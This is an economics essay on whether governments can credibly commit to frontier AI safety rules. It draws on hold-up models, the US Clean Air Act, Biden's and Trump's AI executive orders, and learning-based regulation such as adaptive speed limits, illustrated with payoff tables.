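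| Firms that invest | Tax on dirty output | Profit of each firm | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 111 | 324 |
| One | 80 | 80 for the clean firm, 78 for the dirty one | 335 |
| Both | 0 (no pollution) | 61 | 344 |

The regulator does not tax an industry in which neither firm has invested. With only two sellers, output is already too low, and a tax would reduce it further, harming buyers by more than the avoided pollution is worth. Once one firm is clean, buyers can switch to it, so taxing the other makes sense.

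A firm earns more by staying dirty than by investing, whether its rival stays dirty (111 versus 80) or invests (78 versus 61). So neither firm invests, and society gets 324 instead of 344. If the regulator could commit to a tax of 500, a dirty firm would sell nothing against a clean rival, both firms would invest, and neither would pay the tax.

Breitscheidel and Gersbach assume that the regulator cannot fine a firm for failing to invest. Courts may be unable to verify an investment, particularly in research, because a firm can always claim that it tried and got poor results. An AI developer could say the same about its safety research.

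Gersbach and Glazer find that a pollution tax may fail to solve the problem, as it does in the table, but that tradable permits can. The government caps total pollution and lets firms buy and sell the right to pollute. One possible outcome is that all firms invest and the government willingly keeps the rule, even if no permits change hands and their price is low. Little trading and a low permit price may therefore be a sign that firms have cut pollution a great deal.

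Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, helps explain why trading matters, although his firms are too small to influence the regulator individually. If each firm receives the same fixed allowance, a regulator who sees many firms investing will set a stricter limit, which makes investing more worthwhile for the rest. In the simplest case, either every firm invests or none does. With tradable permits, more investment lowers the permit price, so each further firm has less reason to invest. This leaves only one outcome, which is the best one for society. Karp also finds that if each firm has slightly different private information about the market, there is a single outcome even with fixed allowances, and firms invest as much as a planner limited to fixed allowances would choose.

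Permits would work poorly for catastrophic AI risk, because one developer's careful model does not offset another's dangerous one in the way that a clean factory can offset a dirty one's contribution to total emissions. Breitscheidel and Gersbach's own remedy looks more useful. The regulator commits to giving a dirty firm's tax to its clean competitor, but stays free to adjust the rate. Each firm then invests to avoid subsidising the other. An AI regulator could similarly charge unprepared developers a fee and pay it to prepared ones, if it could measure preparation by results, such as performance on security tests.

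### American car standards after 1970

The closest precedent is the emission standards of the American Clean Air Act of 1970. According to Manheim (2020), in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, the Senate approved the law unanimously and Congress then passed it by an overwhelming vote. Breitscheidel and Gersbach list as evidence of hold-up that the government later weakened and repeatedly delayed the standards. In 1977, after industry claimed that the standards would shut down factories, Congress both weakened and postponed them. In 1988, the government delayed the standards for the 1989 model year.

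Broad support in 1970 makes it unlikely that one party set the standards and the other dropped them as soon as it could. The threat of factory closures also looks like the painful enforcement that the hold-up model predicts. But seven years and several elections separated the 1970 and 1977 votes, so a different Congress gave way. The dates also don't show whether the carmakers held back because they expected a delay or tried to meet the standards and could not.

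*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) is an early game-theoretic analysis of the problem. *An investment contest to influence environmental policy* (Dijkstra, 2004) lists it among the papers that applied Kydland and Prescott's idea to environmental policy. Officials also depend on industry engineers to learn what is feasible. Breitscheidel and Gersbach cite a study of a "cartel of silence" among engineers that kept a government from imposing tighter rules.

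AI regulators are in a similar position, since they face a few large companies that know far more than they do about what those companies could achieve. But a standard that carmakers cannot meet threatens to stop production, whereas most current frontier safety rules require reports, tests, published frameworks and security measures. A developer can comply with those while its data centres keep running.

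### Why utilities fear the opposite

The main objection comes from the regulation of electricity, water and telephone companies, where economists worry that governments will tighten the terms after companies have invested. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They examined how political institutions affect how much room officials have for "administrative expropriation", or using regulation to take the value of what a company has built, and how this affects the sector's performance. Blackmon and Zeckhauser conclude that even a regulator who cares only about consumers does better by committing to repay investors' capital.

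Telephone networks are especially exposed to governments changing the rules after investment because their owners cannot move them or put them to another use, and because a large share of the population would benefit from lower prices. Much of this also applies to data centres and popular AI services, so a developer might reasonably fear that officials will become stricter once it has spent its money.

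Whether sunk investment tempts a government to tighten or relax a rule seems to depend on whether the investment keeps working after the government acts. A power station keeps running when a regulator cuts the price of electricity, so consumers gain, but when a regulator bans the release of a model, its users lose the service. Sunk investment should therefore tempt governments to tighten rules that take a company's money and to relax rules that stop its operations.

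In Dijkstra's 2002 model, the same investment creates both temptations. Suppose a firm's first unit of output is worth 10 to it and each further unit is worth 1 less. Extending its plant raises the value of every unit by 4. The harm each unit does to others starts at zero and rises by 1 with each further unit. The best output for society is 5 units without the extension and 7 with it, and the extension is worth 24 to society before its cost.

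If the regulator uses an output limit, it raises the limit from 5 to 7 once the firm has built the extension. The firm gains 36 because it does not pay for the additional harm of 12, so it will sometimes build when it shouldn't. If the regulator uses a tax, it raises the rate from 5 to 7. The firm pays the higher rate on its whole output, so it gains only 12 and will sometimes not build when it should. Dijkstra adds an exception to the usual case for commitment, which is that with a tax and an investment of fixed size, a government that decides as it goes along sometimes does better than one that commits.

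For frontier AI, the result implies that governments will be most tempted to relax limits on training or release, because these limits leave expensive capacity idle and deprive the public of services it may depend on. Governments will be most tempted to raise taxes on computing power or AI profits, and to tighten price controls and duties to share access. Reporting, testing and security duties are closer to this second group. A developer that has already spent billions on data centres will usually keep operating when compliance becomes somewhat more expensive, so a government can add an audit without losing the service. Sunk investment may therefore make many of today's frontier rules easier to enforce.

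This depends on the company having its capital where the government can reach it. A developer whose data centres are in Texas can threaten to leave a small European market because it would lose little except sales there. Frontier developers also have to keep investing in new models, so a government that wants them to build at home has a reason not to expropriate their investments, but also a stronger reason to relax its safety rules.

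Investment by other groups can push policy in the opposite direction. In Dijkstra's 2004 paper, people harmed by pollution also invest, for instance by building houses or tourist facilities that depend on clean surroundings. With one polluter and one victim, both invest too much, but their effects on policy cancel out, and the government chooses the policy it would have chosen if it could commit in advance. Similarly, as businesses vulnerable to AI-enabled cyberattacks grow, relaxing a security rule might do more damage.

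An accident could also determine whether governments loosen or tighten their rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier AI has become too big to fail, so that companies take too little care because they expect a government rescue. It weighs this against the chance that an AI accident on the scale of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would bring a regulatory backlash. The more likely the backlash, the less a developer can count on a rescue. Officials may already have become stricter after a company had invested. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which deals with halting AI systems already in use, describes a directive that Anthropic contested. Anthropic argued that the bypass at issue was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm.

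Both temptations can discourage safety preparation. A developer that expects the government to relax its rules sees no point in preparing. One that expects officials to demand more whenever it shows that a safeguard works has a reason to hide what it can do. A fixed rule would help in both cases, but the first developer needs to trust that the government will enforce the rule, and the second needs to trust that the government will not tighten it.

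### Who has made the argument for frontier AI

No published work seems to apply the whole argument to frontier AI, which is that sunk investment changes how a government ranks its options, and that developers foresee this change and prepare less. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest. He expects society's dependence on AI to raise the most visible costs of restraint, and rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. He also expects AI companies to gain political power, which he considers reversible.

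But Barnett asks whether governments that come to want restraint will still be able to impose it, while Kydland and Prescott ask whether governments that have promised restraint will still want it. Barnett also thinks the risks of continued development would probably outweigh the immediate costs of restraint, so a government that gave way would be making a mistake. In the flood plain example, by contrast, building the levee is the right decision once the houses are there. Because Barnett is concerned with governments' ability to act, he wants them to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated and develop ways to monitor how companies use chips. These measures would preserve that ability without binding governments to use it.

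*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) comes closer to the theory. It models a regulator who controls how far a technology may advance but may lose the incentive to follow through as the technology improves. It then looks for rules that the regulator would still want to apply at every later point, treating past payments as sunk. Under its assumptions, only one such rule also performs well under uncertainty, a speed limit that adapts over time. If that result carries over to frontier AI, legislators could avoid much of the problem by writing a rule that adjusts, without handing the rule to an independent body.

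Other models of AI safety rules leave out the government's later choice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) has the regulator commit in advance to the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies how minimum requirements, fines and subsidies change what companies invest in safety, and assumes that the regulator enforces them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) takes the level of regulation as given and finds that a weak rule can lead a developer to invest less in safety than it would with no rule.

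The last of these also raises a difficulty for the hold-up story. In some cases its model leaves both the company that builds a general model and the company that adapts it better off under regulation, because the rule guarantees investments that neither could trust the other to make. Such companies would want the government to keep the rule in place. Some developers have recently expressed similar support for regulation in public. *The Law of Stop* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints on AI capabilities, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Endorsing a proposal is easy, and it doesn't show that these companies would prepare for a binding rule. But if they do prefer a rule that binds them all, they have less reason to wait for the government to back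 down.

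## The view that governments simply disagree about the rule

In the flood-plain story, a government wants a rule, announces it, and later wishes it hadn't. In the best-known reversal in American AI policy, the two presidents never agreed on the rule. Joe Biden ordered frontier developers to report their safety tests, and Donald Trump pledged to cancel the order and did so after winning the next election. The case suggests the view that rules change because office-holders want different things, without anyone having to give in to temptation.

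### No agreed objective

Frontier AI policy lacks the agreed objective that Kydland and Prescott's result assumes. It looks more like a planning problem that the economist Robert Pollak studied in 1968 and that they mention in passing. In that problem, successive generations rank outcomes differently, and each does what it thinks best given what it expects later generations to do.

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts four ways people in the field use the term "AI safety": research on making systems pursue the goals their designers intended, tests for dangerous capabilities, engineering to make deployed systems reliable, and the design of institutions to govern frontier developers. Two officials can therefore both support AI safety and still want different laws. Wallsten also recalls that the United States and the United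 Kingdom both refused to sign the joint declaration at the Paris summit of February 2025, but for different reasons. The British government thought it too weak on governance and security, while the American government thought it went too far toward regulation.

Governments with the same aims can also disagree about a rule. If one puts the yearly chance of a disastrous AI-enabled attack at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 2,000, they will rank a costly safety rule differently. The effect on the rule is the same as if their aims differed. But evidence can narrow a dispute about the odds, while it probably can't do much about a dispute over how far the state should direct private companies.

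### Biden's order and Trump's revocation

Biden signed executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons or automate powerful cyberattacks. The companies had to report their training runs, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of adversarial tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law.

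Biden's stated reason was that the country could get AI's benefits only by reducing its risks, so developers and agencies should test systems before people use them. The same order also covered much else, including fair competition, workers' say in how employers use AI, privacy, equity and civil rights.

Trump opposed the order almost at once, promising at a rally in Iowa that December to cancel it on "Day One" of a new term, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican platform of July 2024, quoted in Fortune (2024), repeated the pledge, calling the order dangerous and saying it hindered innovation and promoted "Radical Leftwing ideas". A note to the United States Code on CounselStack, a legal database, dates the revocation to 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Three days later he signed a replacement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance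 America’s AI Leadership* (2025) said Biden's requirements were needlessly burdensome, stifled private innovation and threatened the country's technological lead. The new order, published in the Federal Register (2025), made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. It directed officials to identify everything done under Biden's order that hindered this aim and to suspend, revise or rescind it. The head of a nonprofit group told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen work under Biden's order.

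The timing fits disagreement much better than time inconsistency. Trump promised the revocation within weeks of the order, gave much the same reasons before and after the election, and acted on his first day in office, without waiting to see how burdensome compliance would be. Nothing suggests that he would have kept the order if developers had been better prepared. The revocation fails the second condition of the worked model's five-part test because the government's aims had changed.

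It is less clear how much of the order the two sides disagreed about. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supported Trump, did criticize the provision that singled out models by computing power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the method, arguing in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law by decree. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put the same computing threshold into a statute. So it's possible that the reporting duty was revoked mainly because it was in the same order as things Republicans disliked more.

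Support for regulation may also have been weakening within Biden's own administration. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls the change in the federal stance a "total reversal" but sees early signs of it in an October 2024 speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The speech cast the government as an enabler of frontier AI companies. A second Democratic term might have brought some relaxation. Still, Biden kept the order in force until he left office.

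### Federal policy since the revocation

The administration later opposed binding state rules too. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast reported.

The policy then partly shifted. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes this as a move away from the hands-off approach. An earlier version had allowed 90 days, and Trump had called off a planned signing in May because he worried about America's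 lead over China. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory. Under its terms, the final order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The September accord on "super intelligence" is also voluntary. At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

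### The payoff table with a second government

Suppose that, in the case shown in the worked model's first table, an election falls between the rule's announcement and the date it takes effect, and the rule's opponents win. They face the same developer, but they give less weight to the risk to the public and more to cheap, early products.

| | Value to the rule's supporters | Value to its opponents | Payoff to the developer |
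|---|---|---|---|
| Developer prepared, rule enforced | 70 | 45 | 20 |
| Developer prepared, rule relaxed | 50 | 60 | 25 |
| Developer not prepared, rule enforced | 10 | 5 | −40 |
| Developer not prepared, rule relaxed | 40 | 65 | 50 |

The opponents relax the rule whatever the developer has done. If it has prepared, relaxing is worth 60 to them and enforcing 45. If it hasn't, relaxing is worth 65 and enforcing 5. They most prefer that the developer doesn't prepare and the rule is relaxed (the last row), because they regard most of the preparation as a waste of money. They would never have announced the rule themselves, because even if everybody had believed them and the developer had prepared, enforcing it would have given them only 45.

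Suppose the supporters had found a way to bind whoever came after them. The developer prepares, the opponents have to enforce, and the outcome moves from the last row to the first. The supporters think society has gone from 40 to 70, while the opponents think it has gone from 65 to 45. In the original model, a government that bound itself came out ahead by its own standards, since it would have agreed at either date that 70 beats 40. Here the commitment serves the supporters' aims at the expense of the opponents'. We also can't subtract the loss of 20 from the gain of 30, because each side is using its own scale.

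The commitment could still be justified. Constitutions bind people who would have voted against them, and if the supporters are right about the danger, it may be good that they got their way. But the case for the commitment then depends on their being right.

Time inconsistency and simple disagreement about the rule would look the same to an outsider. In both cases, a government announces a strict rule, the developer doesn't prepare, and the rule is gone by the time it was due to take effect. The treatment of developers that did prepare doesn't settle the matter either. A government that excuses everyone may be in the strict case, where preparation itself creates the temptation to relax the rule, or it may simply dislike the rule.

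Officials' later behaviour is more revealing. A government caught by time inconsistency ends up with 40 when it could have had 70, so it has a reason to look for ways to commit itself next time. Opponents of the rule end up with 65, their best outcome, so they have no such reason. The Trump administration has so far behaved like the opponents. Even when Mythos alarmed it enough to want tests, it specified in its order that the order could not be used to make them compulsory.

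Disagreement also leads each side to want to bind the other, whereas if temptation were the only problem, everyone would want to bind the government to the same rule. American legislators who want strict duties have written them into state statutes, while those who want fewer have asked Congress to stop the states from adding more. A draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft had safety provisions of its own, but it would have stopped states from going further.

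### Tying the hands of whoever comes next

The political scientist Terry Moe built a theory of government agencies on this kind of conflict. *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) starts from the premise that people who hold public power can lose it. A group that has won a new program worries that the next government will neglect the agency or use it against the group. It therefore writes detailed mandates and shields the agency from political oversight, even though this also weakens its own control. Its opponents usually have enough votes to demand a say in the design, and they use it to make the agency slow and easy to obstruct. Moe concludes that many agencies are poorly built for their official purpose because their design is a product of this conflict.

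Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini found a similar motive in public finance. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), two parties that disagree about what to spend money on alternate in office. A party that expects to lose borrows more, spends the money on what it values, and leaves its rival the debt, so the rival has less to spend on things the first party doesn't want. Debt is higher when the parties disagree more and when the governing party is more likely to lose. The government borrows more because it disagrees with its likely successor, not because it is short-sighted or wants to go back on its own plans.

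A government that expected to lose office could fund AI testing, the counterpart of Harstad's green subsidy, to influence its opponents as well as to counter present bias. A government that wanted loose rules could rush through permits for data centers, which would make restraint harder for its successor.

Biden's order had almost none of the protection that Moe describes. A president can undo a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and broad rules would have needed an act of Congress. The American AI Safety Institute fared little better, and Wallsten notes that the government dismantled and repurposed it in less than two years. The FRONTIER Act would be a statute, but its strongest power would belong to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president appoints. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary could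 issue an emergency order suspending a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A president who disliked the law could pick a secretary who would not issue such orders.

In *Delegation in the Regulatory State* (2008), a study of independent regulators in Western Europe, Fabrizio Gilardi distinguishes two reasons for creating them. The first is a credibility problem, in which politicians fear that their own preferences will change. The second is political uncertainty, in which they fear that people with other preferences will replace them. Politicians can respond to both by handing decisions to a body they don't control. If credibility is the reason, we should expect governments to delegate most where they need private investors to trust them, as in electricity or telephones. If political uncertainty is the reason, they should delegate most when they expect to lose office to a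 party that thinks differently. The distinction matters for AI because the usual argument for an insulated regulator relies on the first reason, while the American record so far mostly illustrates the second.

An ordinary statute also protects a rule better against its opponents than against its supporters' own temptation to relax it. To repeal an American law, opponents need the House, the Senate and the president, or two thirds of both chambers, and the law's original supporters will resist. If those supporters have come to prefer relaxing the law, nobody is left to defend it. So if disagreement is the main threat to frontier safety rules, a statute may provide much of the protection that people expect from an independent regulator.

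The same obstacles make a statute hard to pass. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after November's elections, well short of the numbers needed to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to push Congress toward the light-touch rules he favors.

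### The same argument about central banks

Economists have had a version of this dispute over monetary policy. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), Bennett McCallum argued that a central bank with discretion need not create too much inflation, because its officials can see that trying to surprise people will raise prices without creating jobs, and they can decide not to try. He also doubted a popular remedy, a government contract that penalizes the central banker for inflation. He argued that this only moves the problem, because the government has to enforce the contract and has the same reason not to enforce it as it had to inflate in the first place.

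Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, reported in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he never felt the temptation to create surprise inflation there and never saw it in his colleagues. They weren't trying to push unemployment below the level that stable prices allow, so they had nothing to gain from a surprise. He added that central banks had brought down the high inflation of earlier years by choosing tight money and sticking with it, without the devices that theorists recommended. Blinder still favored independence, but because politicians are impatient and the harm from fighting inflation comes before the benefits, which is closer to present bias than to the flood-plain example.

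Defenders of the theory can reply that Blinder worked at an independent bank, so the absence of temptation there shows how well independence works. This is a fair reply, but if a central bank keeps inflation low because the people who run it want low inflation, then independence protects their preference, and somebody has to choose those people. This was workable for independent central banks because, by the 1990s, the main parties in most rich countries wanted low inflation and argued mostly about how to get it. No such agreement exists on frontier AI. An independent AI regulator would need a mandate, and American politicians disagree about what it should be.

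### When a stable rule would suit both sides

People who favor commitment reply that developers don't care why a rule might disappear. Suppose the supporters would reliably enforce the rule if still in office, and the opponents would reliably relax it. Using the table, a developer that prepares gets 20 if the supporters win and 25 if the opponents do, while one that doesn't prepare gets −40 or 50. A developer stops preparing if it thinks the opponents have more than about a 71% chance of being in office, so an even race wouldn't discourage it. If the opponents were likely enough to win, the supporters could end up with an unprepared industry even though they were never tempted to break their word.

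Rival parties may also both do better by agreeing on a rule and keeping to it than by fighting over it at every election. Alesina made this argument for monetary policy in *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-Party System as a Repeated Game* (1987), which models two parties that care differently about inflation and unemployment. Whether the same holds for AI depends on each party's odds of winning and on what each would do without an agreement.

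Suppose the opponents have a 75% chance of holding office when the rule falls due, and the developer doesn't prepare. The opponents relax the rule three times in four. One time in four, the supporters enforce it against an unprepared industry, an outcome both sides strongly dislike. On average, the supporters get 32.5 and the opponents get 50. Suppose instead that the parties agree on a rule at 30% of full strength that neither will change, and that payoffs vary in proportion. The developer's payoff is then 23.5 if it prepares and 23 if it doesn't, so it prepares, but only by a narrow margin. The supporters get 56 and the opponents get 55.5, so both do better than before.

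The gain disappears if the odds move far in either direction. If the opponents' chance is above about 84%, they would rather wait and have no rule at all. If it is below about 70%, the developer prepares anyway, and the compromise only shifts value from one side to the other. In an even race, the supporters lose 4 from the compromise and the opponents gain 3. These limits come from invented numbers, but I think it is generally true that both sides gain from a settled rule when the uncertainty itself does damage they both want to avoid.

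The opponents must also believe that the supporters would enforce the rule against an unprepared industry. If they expected the supporters to back down, as the government in the worked model does, they would expect to get 65 whoever won and would have no reason to compromise. So a party that can't resist the temptation to back down also loses its bargaining power over its rivals.

The deal could last without a court or an independent agency to enforce it. With the odds at 75% in every round, the opponents would gain 4.5 by dropping the compromise after developers had prepared, but would lose 5.5 in each later round if the deal then collapsed for good. They therefore keep to it if they give each round at least 45% of the weight of the one before. The supporters would gain 14 from a breach and lose 23.5 in each later round, so they need slightly less patience. Individual politicians may not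 look that far ahead, but parties expect to contest many elections.

There are some signs of a compromise in Washington. Crowell & Moring report that members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks. OpenAI has asked for a binding national framework with mandatory testing before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In the example, though, the developer does slightly worse with the deal, getting 23.5 instead of an average of 27.5. A company that asks for a settled rule probably expects a benefit that the table leaves out. The Decoder suggests that compulsory reviews would favor large, well-funded companies over cheaper Chinese competitors.

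The parties have not agreed on the terms. If Trahan goes ahead with her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, she will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

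## The view that relaxation reflects what regulators learn

The people who wrote a rule would themselves support some relaxations of it. Legislators who make developers test every new model for help with biological weapons are partly guessing at the danger. If several generations of models turn out to add nothing to what a textbook offers, or a cheap filter blocks the dangerous answers, the same legislators, with the same aims, may want to drop the expensive tests, and they would be right to. A contingent rule, which states in advance on what evidence it will change, lets them do so without breaking their word.

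A relaxed rule may therefore be a good rule working as intended. How far this applies to frontier AI depends on how regulators learn about the technology and whether developers still prepare for a rule that may be withdrawn.

### Waiting to learn and deploying to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, one industry at a time, from an old technology to a faster-growing one such as generative AI. The new technology may have widespread harmful uses, and if these come to light, some industries will be unable to switch back. People learn whether the danger is real only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that the technology is safe. In the paper's illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance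 therefore falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

Under the best policy, industries where the damage would be smallest adopt first, and the others follow gradually as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its capabilities. These adoption times assume damage worth one to five times an industry's output and a 50% chance that an industry can't go back to its old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are.

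Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the harm. A tax on using the technology can correct that if it equals the expected harm to everyone else. The right tax falls as regulators become more confident in the technology and rises as the technology becomes more capable. With the illustration's slower growth rate, the tax falls by about 1.4% a year at first. But if a disaster typically took 40 years to appear instead of 20, the tax would rise every year, even with no accident. So a regulator that learns honestly doesn't always relax the rules, and several years without an accident are not enough to justify relaxation if the technology is improving faster than confidence in it.

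In a footnote, Acemoglu and Lensman say they leave out taxes that the government would impose only after a disaster, partly because such taxes may not be credible. Such a tax could help only if firms expected it beforehand, because by the time it is imposed, every firm that can abandon the technology has done so and the tax no longer changes anyone's choice.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his model, harm shows up only if people use AI, and wider use makes this more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4 in each period. Full use in the first period reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. The table gives the best level of use in the first period.

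| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, and use can be reversed | Learning from use, and use cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Two thirds |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

(These figures come from Gans's payoff function, since some of the formulas derived from it in the manuscript contain algebra slips.)

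A government that sees a 35% chance of AI being harmful, and can't learn more, would forbid AI. If it can learn from use and reverse course, it expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but it has a 65% chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second. Allowing use is therefore the careful choice, and the government would learn nothing from a pause. If nobody can reverse the use, the same government should wait, and an optimistic one should hold back a third of the use.

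Gans's argument is strongest for harms that only appear when many people use a system, such as the effects of a new social media algorithm. He has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and mostly sets aside catastrophic risk. Frontier safety rules target catastrophic risk, and regulators would learn the most about it from the event they are trying to prevent. They therefore have to learn mostly from near misses and tests.

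Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must try it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a trial, it uses the results to decide between public release and withdrawal. This should also weaken the temptation to relax rules once investment is sunk, since fewer hospitals and businesses depend on a system that has only been in a sandbox. The effect is smaller if the developer builds its data centres during the trial.

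### A cap that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo combine the two kinds of learning. In each period of their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scale increases the gain or the harm. The firm is more eager to scale than the regulator, because it suffers less from the harm or gains more from success. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator can't tell what they are. Some facts about the technology emerge only at scale and others only with time, while a side effect may take both to appear.

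The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm from going further. It charges the firm nothing below that cap and recalculates the cap as new evidence arrives.

The paper proves that no other policy guarantees society a better result in the worst case, across everything the firm might know and every preference of this eager kind. The firm may know no more than the regulator, in which case no policy can do better than the regulator steering the technology directly. That result is therefore the most any policy can guarantee, and the cap never does worse. If the firm goes right up to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it must have learned something discouraging, and because the firm is the more eager of the two, news bad enough to stop it would also have stopped the regulator.

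This reasoning fails under a tax, because a firm might then stop to save money even when the news is good. Having no limit is worse. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper in which learning comes only from development, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show how a firm can remain just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop. This happens naturally when harm is rare and enormous, because every month without a disaster is mildly reassuring. They conclude that regulators should move the limit only when their own beliefs about safety change.

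*Technology Speed Limits* finds in its second theorem that, among the policies with the best guarantee, the plain cap is the only one a regulator would keep without being bound to it. The others add something to the cap, such as a payment that grows as the firm approaches it. A later regulator would want to cancel the payment, because the firm would then be more willing to hold back on bad news. The plain cap includes no such promise, and it is the limit the regulator would choose again at every later date, with the evidence it has by then.

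That result strongly supports the view that flexible AI rules need no independent body to protect them, but it depends on assumptions that remove much of the original problem. The model assumes that the regulator's aims never change, which rules out a new administration with different aims. It also assumes that technology cannot be reversed, which is why caution has so much value. If regulators could order a firm to withdraw a model and undo its effects, they might let firms scale further to learn more, as in Gans's reversible case. The paper's test for whether a regulator keeps its policy is also weaker than Kydland and Prescott's. The regulator abandons a policy only for one that would never do worse, whatever the firm knows or wants, and would sometimes do better. A regulator confident about what a particular company wants could still be tempted to make an exception.

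Most importantly, the firm chooses only how far to scale, not how much to prepare for safety. In one extension, the harm becomes easier to prevent over time, for example because researchers find better safeguards, but the rate of improvement doesn't depend on what the firm expects from the regulator. In the worked model, by contrast, the difficulty began when a developer stayed unprepared because it expected the government to back down. The theorem therefore shows that learning need not create time inconsistency, but it doesn't address what a government would do about an unprepared industry. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

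### The payoff table when the risk may prove low

Safety preparation can go back into the picture if we extend the first payoff table from the worked model. Suppose that table describes what happens if the risk proves high. With probability p, the risk proves low, everybody learns this before the rule takes effect, and the rule lapses as its authors provided. If the government enforces the rule whenever the risk proves high, the developer expects:

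- if it prepares, 20(1 − p) + 25p = 20 + 5p
- if it doesn't, −40(1 − p) + 50p = −40 + 90p

The developer prepares as long as p is below 60/85, or about 0.71. This is the same threshold as in the earlier case of an expected change of government, because the developer cares only about how likely the rule is to disappear. A rule with an even chance of lapsing can therefore still lead developers to prepare.

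To compare policies, we also need society's payoffs if the risk proves low. If the developer has prepared, we assume society gets 55 when the government enforces the rule and 65 when the government relaxes it. If the developer has not prepared and the government relaxes the rule, society gets 90, because no money was wasted on preparation. Society's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Policy | Risk proves low 30% of the time | Risk proves low 60% of the time |
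|---|---|---|
| Contingent rule, with the government bound to it | 68.5 | 67 |
| Rule enforced whatever the evidence | 65.5 | 61 |
| Government free to choose on the day | 55 | 70 |

The contingent rule always does better than the rigid one here, and its advantage is larger when good news is more likely. *Optimal Commitment Under Uncertainty* (Jakob and Brunner, 2014) describes the same trade-off for climate policy. A regulator that commits to a fixed emissions target reduces the risk of time inconsistency but loses the flexibility to respond to new information, and so falls short of the best outcome.

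Above about 55%, preparation costs society more on average than it is worth, but developers would still prepare for the contingent rule up to 71%. If officials already expect good news, they do better to gather evidence before imposing an expensive duty, so society loses nothing if the threat of that duty isn't credible.

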